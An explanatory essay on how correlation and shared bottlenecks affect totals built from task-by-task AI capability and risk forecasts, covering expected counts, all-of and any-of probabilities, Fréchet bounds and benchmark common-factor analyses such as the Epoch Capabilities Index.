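# Combining Task-by-Task AI Forecasts When Tasks Share Bottlenecks

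## What task forecasts are added up to show

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and of the harm it could cause, often begin with single tasks, such as drafting a contract or finding a flaw in a program. A forecaster predicts whether, when or how well AI will do each task, then combines the predictions into one figure. Each prediction is a *task-level forecast*, which can be a probability, a date or a score, and the combined figure is a *total*. A total might be the share of all work that AI can do, the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, or the year in which AI can handle every part of a job.

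People often combine task forecasts into a total by simply adding, averaging or multiplying them. Whether the result is right depends on how the task outcomes are correlated, which the separate forecasts leave out. If forty tasks all depend on one ability that AI lacks, most of them will fail together now and succeed together later, so forty forecasts about them carry much less information than forty forecasts about independent tasks would.

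### Why forecasters work task by task

This practice predates its use in AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with one mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the safety systems that may or may not respond. With both methods, analysts estimate a risk that nobody can judge from experience by answering many smaller questions about pumps, valves and operators, then combining the answers according to the logic of the tree.

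AI forecasters split their questions for similar reasons. Anyone with access to a model can give it a spreadsheet to fix and check the result, but nobody can run an experiment on "half of office work". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a broad question makes an expert consider several factors at once, which lowers accuracy, whereas a narrow one can be judged more or less on its own. (Their organisation, SaferAI, builds numerical models of AI risk.) Narrow steps are also easier to match to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI models, because a benchmark usually measures one narrow ability. Splitting a risk into steps also shows where the difficulty lies, so defenders know which step to make harder and researchers know which estimate most needs work.

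The same group describes the drawbacks of splitting a forecast into steps. An expert estimating whether a state-backed team will get into a network can draw on what she knows of how such attempts end, without listing every route. If she has to list the routes, she will leave out some real ones. Finer steps also let each expert picture a different mechanism, so the combined numbers may not describe any scenario that could occur.

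In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the occupations in a US government database task by task, but wrote that it was unclear how far occupations break down into tasks at all. If the breakdown does not hold, they wrote, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites this reservation and adds that a list of tasks misses tacit knowledge, working relationships and whatever connects one task to the next. No method of combining forecasts can restore what the list leaves out, so this problem would remain even if the correlation problem were solved.

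### What a task-level forecast looks like

Some forecasts extrapolate AI success rates on individual tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade AI answers to realistic examples of more than 6,000 job tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, success rates on most text-based tasks in their data will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, which they regard as an upper bound.

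Other forecasts rest on judgement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed at making and deploying malware, one step of an attack on a large company. The starting figure without AI was 25%. The experts put it at 30% to 35% with the language models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that had mastered Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The increase in a person's chance of success, or in expected harm, due to AI help is called *uplift*. The study was a small pilot. Seven experts answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two participants who had misread what they were estimating.

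Studies of the labour market mostly use exposure scores. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) give a job task a score of 1 if a general-purpose AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, ½ if that would require further software, deeper integration or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. They then average the scores over a job, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working week. They stress that this average is not the share of the job that AI will automate. A score of ½ also does not mean a probability of one half, so multiplying the scores across a job would not give the chance that AI can do all of it.

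Many forecasts also use a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve of success against human time. For o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, the curve crossed 50% at around 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A time horizon summarises performance over many tasks, and tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for models, so a model with a two-hour horizon may still be unable to do some two-hour tasks.

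### Three things a total can ask

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of pooling forecasts from several language models, uses the weather to illustrate the difference between single and combined questions. A single question is whether it will rain tomorrow in City A, and a combined question is whether it will rain tomorrow in both City A and City B. To extend the example, suppose a promoter has ten open-air concerts tomorrow, each in a different city, and a rain forecast for each city.

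If she wants to know how many audiences will get wet, she needs a *count total*, which is the number or share of items in a set that turn out a certain way. The share of job tasks that AI can do is also a count total.

She may also have sold a live broadcast that goes ahead only if all ten sites stay dry. She then needs an *all-of total*, the chance that everything in the set succeeds. The chance that an attack succeeds is also an all-of total if the failure of any step makes the whole attack fail. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a whole job is another, although that total is a date rather than a probability.

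An insurer that must pay out if it rains on any of several concerts needs an *any-of total*, the chance that at least one event in a set happens. Forecasters use this total when several separate routes lead to the same harm.

All of these people hold the same ten forecasts, but they combine them differently because they are asking different questions. Real models often nest one kind of total inside another. For example, a burglary may require both getting in and getting out, which is an all-of total, while getting in could mean using either the door or the window, which is an any-of total.

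### Outcomes that move together

The simplest ways of combining forecasts assume *independence*, which means that learning the outcome of one task tells you nothing about another. Tomorrow's rain in Lisbon and tomorrow's rain in Osaka come close to this. Two towns an hour apart do not, because the same weather front usually soaks both or misses both. Their outcomes show *correlation*: they tend to go together. (Correlation can also be negative, as when a storm will pass either north or south of a mountain range and rain on one side makes rain on the other less likely.)

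The front is an example of a *common factor*, an unobserved quantity that moves many outcomes together. For AI, the obvious candidate is general capability. If a new model turns out stronger than expected, it will probably do better on both accounting and chemistry, and Kwa and colleagues found substantial correlation between the tasks that models can complete. In an attack, the common factor may be the attacker's skill, which Murray and colleagues give as a cause that affects several steps. A forecaster's own mistakes can also be a common factor. Someone who has misjudged the pace of AI progress will have misjudged it for every task on the list, so the errors will not cancel.

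People who build risk models know that variables can depend on one another, but modelling this takes effort and data. Jackson and colleagues observe that some simpler models of cyber risk treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Even the more elaborate SaferAI method leaves out some links, such as how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, though its designers would expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work.

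Forecasters can account for dependence by estimating a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. If it is raining in the first town, rain in the next town is more likely, and a forecaster who knows this can give the higher figure. Similarly, the experts in the malware study estimated the malware step on the assumption that the group had already succeeded in the steps before it. A group that has come that far is probably more skilled than average, so the estimate should be higher than for attackers picked at random, but experts may not make that adjustment.

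A *hazard rate* is the chance that a failure or other event happens in the next unit of time or work, given that it hasn't happened yet. A new washing machine may have a high hazard rate in its first weeks, when faulty parts fail, then a low one for some years, then a rising one as it wears out. For an AI system on a long assignment, the hazard rate might be the chance that it makes a fatal mistake in the next ten minutes of work, given that it hasn't made one yet. Whether that rate stays level or falls as the work goes on affects how quickly the chance of success drops as tasks get longer.

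### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Writers on AI use the word "bottleneck" for two situations that need different treatment. One is a *shared bottleneck*, a single missing capability or condition that holds back many tasks at once. For example, a woman who has just moved abroad and cannot read the local language fails at the tax form, the lease and the letter from the school for the same reason. When she learns to read the language, she becomes able to handle all three at about the same time.

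Now suppose she wants to open a café, and the city grants a licence only after a kitchen inspection. Even with perfect accounts and a signed lease, she cannot open without the inspection. The inspection is a *limiting task*, one that holds back the whole project because the other tasks cannot replace it. Economists call it a weak link.

A shared bottleneck makes several tasks likely to succeed or fail together, while a limiting task is one that the overall result requires. Either can exist without the other. The inspection can be a limiting task even if it has no cause in common with her other errands, and her trouble with the language hurts several errands even if her only goal is to finish as many as she can. But one capability can be both. If the licence also requires a written exam in the local language, her trouble with the language also keeps the café from opening.

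*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which deals with where to set limits on dangerous AI capabilities, gives a clear example of limiting tasks. An attack may involve a chain of stages, some informational and others physical. If the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed, even very large AI help with the informational ones may barely raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, makes the related point that labour forecasts based on the share of steps exposed to AI can mislead when the steps depend on one another. Mouchel and colleagues apply a similar idea within single tasks. The AI models that rate tasks for them must first split each task into subtasks and base the rating on those that take up most of the time, so that speeding up a minor part does not make the whole task count as exposed.

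Shared bottlenecks are harder to observe. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used language models in place of experts, and the models' explanations often mentioned narrow bottlenecks that, once passed, would allow much greater offensive ability. This is suggestive, but it is the opinion of simulated experts, and it does not establish whether such a bottleneck is shared, limiting or both.

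Another approach is to look for the sudden jumps in performance that should occur when a shared bottleneck is removed. Mertens and colleagues did something close to this. They contrast "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly masters a narrow band of tasks, with "rising tides", in which performance improves gradually and broadly, and they find mostly tides. This is evidence against sudden collective breakthroughs in the kind of work they tested, but it is weaker evidence against correlation between tasks. They had screened out tasks on which a language model offered little help, which presumably removed many of the tasks that depend on an ability no such model has. Broad improvement is also itself a common factor, since tasks can improve together even when they improve slowly.

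A forecaster with a list of task-level forecasts has to ask whether the total is a count of tasks, requires all of them, or requires any one of them, and which outcomes share a cause. The answers bear on when combining the forecasts overstates or understates the total, and what forecasters can do about it.

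## How correlation changes each kind of total

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of managing each of ten tasks by the end of next year. In case A the tasks are independent. In case B all ten wait on one shared bottleneck, say the ability to read engineering drawings reliably. There is a 50% chance that developers clear the bottleneck in time. If they don't, AI fails all ten tasks. If they do, AI succeeds at each task with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance for any single task is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as in case A, so the ten task-level forecasts cannot reveal which case holds. The totals are very different:

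| Total | Case A: independent | Case B: shared bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Chance of two, three or four successes | 70% | 8% |
| Chance of five or more | 15% | 42% |
| Chance of all ten | 0.0006% | 0.3% |
| Chance of at least one | 97% | 50% |

### The expected count and its spread

Score each task 1 if AI succeeds and 0 if it fails. The *expected value* of a score is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a task with a 30% chance this is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3, which is just the probability of success. The number of successes, N, is the sum of the scores, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

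E[N] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This rule, *linearity of expectation*, holds whatever the correlation. If correlation makes success on both of two tasks five percentage points more likely, "only the first succeeds" and "only the second succeeds" must each become five points less likely, because each task's own probability has not changed. The extra double successes add two tasks each and the lost single successes remove one task each, so the expected number of successes stays the same. The rule also applies to shares, so the expected share of a working week that AI can do is the sum of each task's probability times its share of the week.

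Correlation does change how far the count is likely to fall from its average. The usual measure of this is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the expected value. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is in the same units as the count. The distance of N from its expected value is the sum of the ten tasks' distances from theirs, and squaring that sum produces one squared term for each task and two cross terms for each pair. A squared term averages p(1 − p). A cross term averages the *covariance* of the two tasks, which for success and failure is

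Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = P(both succeed) − pᵢpⱼ

The covariance is positive when two tasks succeed together more often than they would if they were independent. Putting the terms together gives

Var(N) = (sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all tasks) + 2 × (sum of Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over all pairs)

In case A the covariances are zero, so the variance is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and the standard deviation is 1.4. In case B any two tasks both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, compared with 0.09 under independence, so each pair has a covariance of 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, so the variance is 2.1 + 2 × 45 × 0.09 = 10.2 and the standard deviation is 3.2.

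Dividing a pair's covariance by p(1 − p) gives its correlation, here 0.09 / 0.21 = 0.43. When all n tasks have the same probability p, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance simplifies to

Var(N) = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The bracket grows with the number of tasks, so a correlation that looks negligible for one pair can matter a great deal for many tasks. With 100 tasks and a correlation of only 0.05, the bracket is 5.95 and the standard deviation is 2.4 times what it would be if the tasks were independent. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a guide for risk analysts, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) count the idea that small correlations are safe to ignore as one of their field's myths. They acknowledge that ignoring small correlations often does little harm to an estimate of an average, but risk analysts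 mostly care about extreme outcomes.

The bracket also shows how many independent tasks would produce the same variation in the share of successes as a list of correlated tasks. At a correlation of 0.43, ten tasks are equivalent to 2.1 independent tasks, and forty are equivalent to 2.26. The equivalent number cannot exceed 1/0.43, or about 2.3, however long the list is.

Pooling estimates has a similar ceiling. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) works out how much information several AI agents provide when they run on the same model and extract a figure from the same evidence. Adding agents helps average out their individual errors, but neither more agents nor more varied prompts can remove an error they all make. The paper estimated this shared error from repeated extractions by a real language model and found that the ceiling matters in practice. *Automated alignment is harder than you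 think* (2026) raises the same worry about safety research done by AI. The agents share weights and training data, their human reviewers share biases, and the research rests on shared assumptions. Someone who combines many such papers into an overall safety assessment can reach the wrong verdict if they misjudge how much the papers' uncertainties overlap, even if every paper is correct.

In case B, even the right standard deviation doesn't show that the outcomes fall into two groups. AI manages none of the ten tasks half the time and about six the other half. The expected count is three, but the probability of exactly three successes is only 2%. A forecaster who predicts "about three" successes has the average right but will be wrong about the outcome more than nine times in ten.

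### Needing all, or needing any

If the tasks are independent, the all-of total is the product of the success probabilities, and the any-of total is 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities. In Case A, the probability of succeeding at all ten tasks is 0.3¹⁰, or 0.0006%, and the probability of succeeding at one or more is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

In case B, each probability equals its value if the bottleneck clears, multiplied by the 0.5 chance that it does. The chance of all ten successes is 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.3%, which is 512 times the figure under independence. The chance of at least one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰), or just under 50%. If the bottleneck clears, at least one success is almost certain, so nearly all the uncertainty is about whether it clears.

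Murray and colleagues handle shared steps in much the same way in SaferAI's risk models. They multiply probabilities along a single attack path and combine alternative paths with the any-of formula, stating that they assume the paths are independent. When two paths share a step, Murray and colleagues calculate that step directly instead of combining the path totals as if they were independent.

Adding up the probabilities overstates an any-of total when tasks can succeed together, because the sum is the expected count. It counts an outcome with six successes six times, whereas an any-of total should count it once. For the ten tasks, the sum is 3, or 300%, which is impossible for a probability. For rare events the sum can be a good approximation, because overlaps are rare too. Ten independent events with a 0.1% chance each have a 0.996% chance of producing at least one, and adding gives 1%.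 But if all ten have the same cause and only ever happen together, the chance of at least one is 0.1%, and the sum is ten times too high.

Often a forecaster has the single probabilities and no idea how the tasks are linked. Even so, the single probabilities limit what the totals can be:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the smaller of 1 and (p₁ + … + pₙ)

the larger of 0 and (p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ smallest pᵢ

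The upper limit on the any-of total is called *Boole's inequality*, or the union bound, and the full set of limits is usually called the *Fréchet bounds*. According to Ferson and colleagues, the logician George Boole knew at least the limits on the all-of total by 1854, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) that nobody can narrow the limits without knowing something about the dependence.

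The chance of at least one success is no lower than the chance of success at the easiest task, and no higher than the sum of the tasks' success probabilities, which counts every overlap more than once. The chance of success at every task is no higher than the chance of success at the hardest one. The lower limit on the all-of total comes from applying Boole's inequality to failures. The chance that at least one task fails is no more than the sum of the failure probabilities, so the chance that none fails is at least one minus that sum.

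How useful the bounds are depends on the numbers. A chain of ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time works between 90% and 99% of the time, however the steps are linked. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the range widens to between 0% and 90%. For the ten tasks at 30%, the all-of total lies between 0% and 30% and the any-of total between 30% and 100%, ranges too wide to be of much use. Analysts still use such bounds when they have nothing better. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends them where no model of the dependence is defensible. Its method holds the distribution of each input fixed and searches all possible forms of dependence between the inputs for the lowest and highest results.

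Information about pairs of events can narrow the range, though not always by much. Boole's inequality uses only the sum of the probabilities, while other bounds also use the probability that each pair of events happens together (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017, *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*). *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) works out how much a forecaster gains from knowing that every pair of events is independent. Boole's upper limit is then at most 4/3 of the best possible one, so this knowledge lowers the limit by at most a quarter. The gain is small because events can be independent in pairs and still depend on one another as a group. For example, toss two fair coins and ask whether the first shows heads, whether the second shows heads, and whether the two match. Any two of the answers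 are independent, but together they determine the third.

### The direction of the error

An analyst may be confident that tasks tend to succeed together but unable to estimate how strongly they are correlated. Ferson and colleagues give the example of machine parts with a similar history of manufacture and repair, which an analyst could reasonably assume to be positively dependent. Knowing only that the dependence is positive is enough to tell whether a calculation that assumes independence is too high or too low.

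The proof comes from Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*. Some quantities, such as the score on task 1 or the number of successes among the other nine, never fall when another task succeeds. A set of tasks is *associated* if no two such quantities have a negative covariance. Independent events are associated, and so are any outcomes that can only improve as the underlying independent events improve. Tasks that share a bottleneck meet this condition. In case B, each task succeeds if the bottleneck clears and a separate chance event for that task goes in its favor, and neither of these can turn a success into a failure.

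Now compare success at task 1 with success at all nine other tasks. Association means that their covariance is not negative, so the chance of all ten successes is at least p₁ times the chance of the other nine. Repeating the argument for task 2 and onwards gives

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The same argument works for failures. The chance that every task fails is at least the product of the failure probabilities, so the chance of at least one success is at most what it would be if the tasks were independent.

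When tasks are positively correlated in this way, assuming independence understates all-of totals and overstates any-of totals. It gives the right expected count but too narrow a range around it. The rule also narrows the ranges that the Fréchet bounds allow for the ten tasks, to between 0.0006% and 30% for the all-of total and between 30% and 97% for the any-of total. These ranges are still wide, but the forecaster knows that the independent figure is at the bottom of the all-of range and the top of the any-of range.

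Before applying the rule, it helps to say whether the events are successes or failures. Suppose the ten tasks are ten safeguards, each with a 30% chance of stopping an accident. The chance that at least one works is an any-of total, so assuming independence overstates it. The chance that all ten fail and the accident happens is an all-of total, so assuming independence understates it. That chance is 2.8% in case A and 50% in case B. Engineers know this problem from backup systems, where a fire or a flood can disable several components at once. According to a fault-tree handbook cited by Ferson and colleagues, such common causes often outweigh random hardware failures.

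Some totals require a minimum number of successes that is more than one but fewer than all, as a majority vote does. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three language models as judges of how prediction markets should pay out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 91% of the time, a gain of about nine percentage points over a single model. The actual gain was about one point. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so when one model was wrong, a second was often wrong too. The same arithmetic applies when one model attempts different tasks, rather than different models judging the same questions as in this study.

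Correlation made the majority less reliable because a majority requires only two right answers out of three, and the models average about two and a half. When the number required is above the average, correlation can make reaching it more likely. Among the ten tasks, where the expected count is three, the chance of five or more successes rises from 15% in case A to 42% in case B.

### When the average itself depends on correlation

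Linearity of expectation applies when a total is a plain or fixed-weight sum of tasks, but many quantities people care about are not such sums. Suppose a client pays $1 million if all ten tasks in a project succeed and nothing otherwise. The expected payment, $1 million times the chance that all ten succeed, is about $6 in case A and about $3,000 in case B. If the client needs only one working solution and pays the same amount for it, the expected payment is about $970,000 in case A and $500,000 in case B. The task-level forecasts and the expected count are the same in both cases.

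Harm can also grow faster than the number of things that go wrong. A hospital might cope with one failed system but not with six on the same day. Suppose ten systems each have a 30% chance of failing, and the damage equals the square of the number that fail. The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average:

E[N²] = Var(N) + E[N]²

Expected damage is therefore 2.1 + 9 = 11.1 in case A and 10.2 + 9 = 19.2 in case B. Correlation raises it by more than 70%, although the expected number of failures is three in both cases. If damage rose quickly with the first failure and then levelled off, correlation would reduce expected damage. Correlation can likewise raise or lower expected benefits, depending on how the tasks combine. Economists use a production function to describe how the tasks of a firm or an economy combine into output.

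Multiplying uncertain quantities raises a similar problem. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly damage from a type of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. For any two quantities, the expected value of the product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Multiplying the averages is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero. Suppose there will be either 10 or 30 attackers, making one attempt each, and their chance of success will be either 10% or 30%, with both values equally likely in each case. Multiplying the averages gives 20 × 0.2 = 4 successful attacks. But if easier targets attract more attackers, so that 10 attackers always have a 10% chance and 30 attackers always have a 30% chance, the expected number of successes is one in the first case and nine in the second, for an average of five.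 SaferAI's models leave out this link, so to that extent they probably understate expected harm.

### Tasks that compete

Outcomes can also be negatively correlated, so that success on one task makes success on another less likely. In case C, a firm has ten candidate tasks for automation but only enough staff to automate three. It picks three at random and succeeds with all of them. Each task again has a 30% chance, and the expected count is again 3, but the count is now always 3. The chance of at least one success is therefore 100%, and the chance of all ten is zero. Assuming independence here overstates the all-of total, understates the any-of total and makes the range of the count too wide, the reverse of its errors under positive correlation.

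Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, proved that in general the inequalities for associated tasks reverse when outcomes are *negatively associated*, meaning that good results in one group of tasks never tend to go with good results in a separate group. Their examples include drawing items from a fixed stock without putting them back, as the firm does when it assigns staff.

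Routes to the same goal may also compete. In the SaferAI method, an attacker can smuggle out stolen data through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but the risk of exposure means that choosing one route rules out the other. If each route's probability already includes the chance that the attacker chooses it, the any-of total is exactly the sum of the two, which is Boole's upper limit.

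However, the tasks in a long list cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. A variance cannot be negative, so when every pair among n tasks has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). The limit is −0.11 for ten tasks, which case C reaches, and −0.01 for a hundred. Positive correlation can reach 1 for a list of any length if the tasks are equally likely to succeed.

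A shared bottleneck and competition can also occur together. Suppose developers clear the bottleneck of case B with probability 0.5, and then have enough computing power to complete exactly six of the ten tasks, chosen at random. Each task still has a 30% chance, and the correlation between any two is 0.37, nearly as high as in case B. The chance of at least one success is 50%, well below the 97% that independence implies. The chance of all ten is zero, so independence overstates the all-of total too, even though the tasks are positively correlated. A forecaster who knows only that every pair of tasks is positively correlated can therefore be sure that independence makes the range of the count too narrow, but not whether it overstates or understates the all-of total.

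## How strongly AI performance on different tasks moves together

The size of the error from assuming tasks are independent depends on how strongly they are correlated. Researchers have published several correlation estimates, but most are for a different correlation from the one a forecaster needs.

Suppose a researcher studies two kinds of task, summarising contracts and repairing programs. If she tests many models on both, she will probably find that models good at one are also good at the other, which is correlation *across models*. If she gives one model several batches of nearly identical contracts, she might find that it tends to pass or fail a whole batch, which is correlation *among similar tasks*. If she forecasts how well AI will do each kind of task in 2028, she might later find that she was too hopeful about both, which is correlation *between forecast errors*.

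The uncertainty in a forecast total depends on how correlated the forecast errors are, because the number of successes ends up far from its expected value when many forecasts miss in the same direction. The correlation between task scores across models is only indirect evidence of how correlated those errors are. Suppose scores on two kinds of task rise by 10 percentage points a year, and each model also deviates from the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently for each kind. Among models released evenly over five years, the two scores correlate at 0.96 because later models are better at both. But a forecaster who knows the trend can only be wrong about the deviations, so the forecast errors for the two kinds of task are uncorrelated.

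If a chip shortage sets every developer back by a year, nearly all forecasts for that year will be too high. Comparing models released in the same month won't reveal this shared error, because the shortage held them all back equally.

To measure the correlation between forecast errors directly, researchers would need dated forecasts for many tasks over several separate periods. Forty forecasts that come due in the same year share that year's surprises, so they give only one observation of the common error. Benchmark studies instead measure how scores on different tasks correlate across models.

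### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence. Since 2023 researchers have applied his approach to language models, using benchmarks as the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews the early results. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, the largest of which they labelled comprehension. Ilić and Gignac later found one general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.

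The simplest method is *principal component analysis*. An analyst puts all benchmarks on a common scale, then looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how nearly the benchmarks rank models along a single line. If all k benchmarks had the same correlation r with one another, the share would be

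share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

This is 8% for twelve unrelated benchmarks and 100% for twelve perfectly correlated ones. *Factor analysis* is a related method that divides up only the *common variance*, the part that benchmarks share, so its percentages are not comparable with shares of total variance.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 copy of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Only 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used data from Artificial Analysis, so its similar result does not independently confirm Zhu's. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for a smaller and mostly older set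 of models.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component or factor | Share after removing the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance | 77% |
| Zhu, principal components | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of total variance | – |
| Zhu, three factors | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variance | 59.6% |

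The share of variance that the first component captures depends on which benchmarks are included. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports a share of only about half. That analysis included video questions and tests of operating a computer, and it estimated missing scores, either of which might explain the lower figure.

Part of the correlation between benchmarks arises because scores on all of them rise over time. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove this trend, he fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyses how far each model falls above or below it. This lowers the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu makes a similar adjustment, which reduces the largest factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. The interval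 around that reduction runs from −5 to +33 points, so the adjustment could make no difference.

The adjusted figures are closer to what a forecaster needs, because she also knows the trend. But they still compare models with one another. A model may fall below the trend line on every benchmark because its developer made it small and cheap, which would not surprise someone forecasting what the best AI will do.

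A forecaster also can't use a correlation between benchmarks as if it were a correlation between tasks. A benchmark score averages many tasks, which removes most of the luck and quirks of each one. Suppose two benchmarks have 100 tasks each, and any two of the 200 tasks correlate at only 0.05. The benchmark scores then correlate at 0.05 / (5.95/100) = 0.84, where 5.95 is 1 + 99 × 0.05, the variance factor for 100 tasks. A forecaster who put 0.84 into the formula for single tasks would make the range of her count almost four times too wide.

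Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was statistically clear with linear prediction methods, but with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the three factors did worse than the average. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but it is uncertain how much a second or third would add.

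### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a common factor into a working scale. It gives each model one capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula that connects them is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

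The fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the known scores. Not every model needs to have taken every test, because two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

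This is a common-factor model in the strict sense. Given an AI model's capability, C, the formula treats the remaining variation in its scores on different benchmarks as independent, so C accounts for all the correlation between benchmarks.

A forecaster could use such a model to estimate how her errors will correlate. Suppose she thinks the best AI at some future date is equally likely to score 140 or 150 on the index, and she treats a benchmark score as the chance of success on each of its tasks. The AI then has a 25% chance of solving an ARC-AGI task if it scores 140 and a 72% chance if it scores 150, which gives any two such tasks a correlation of 0.22. For two WeirdML tasks the correlation is only 0.04, because the chance of success changes less with capability. The index provides only the curves in this calculation, so the forecaster has to add her own uncertainty about future capability.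 If she were certain that the future score would be 145, the correlation would be zero, however strongly benchmark scores correlate across today's models.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really one number, but they use a single scale for simplicity. Their formula fits fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Epoch AI found something similar in its second principal component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on this component tended to be strong at operating software and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

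The same essay gives two explanations for the dominance of one factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves AI at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much alike in both worlds, but forecast errors might differ, at least for tasks that developers neglect. AI should improve at those tasks anyway in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could stay poor at them for years as the index rises. A fall in investment would slow progress on many tasks in either world.

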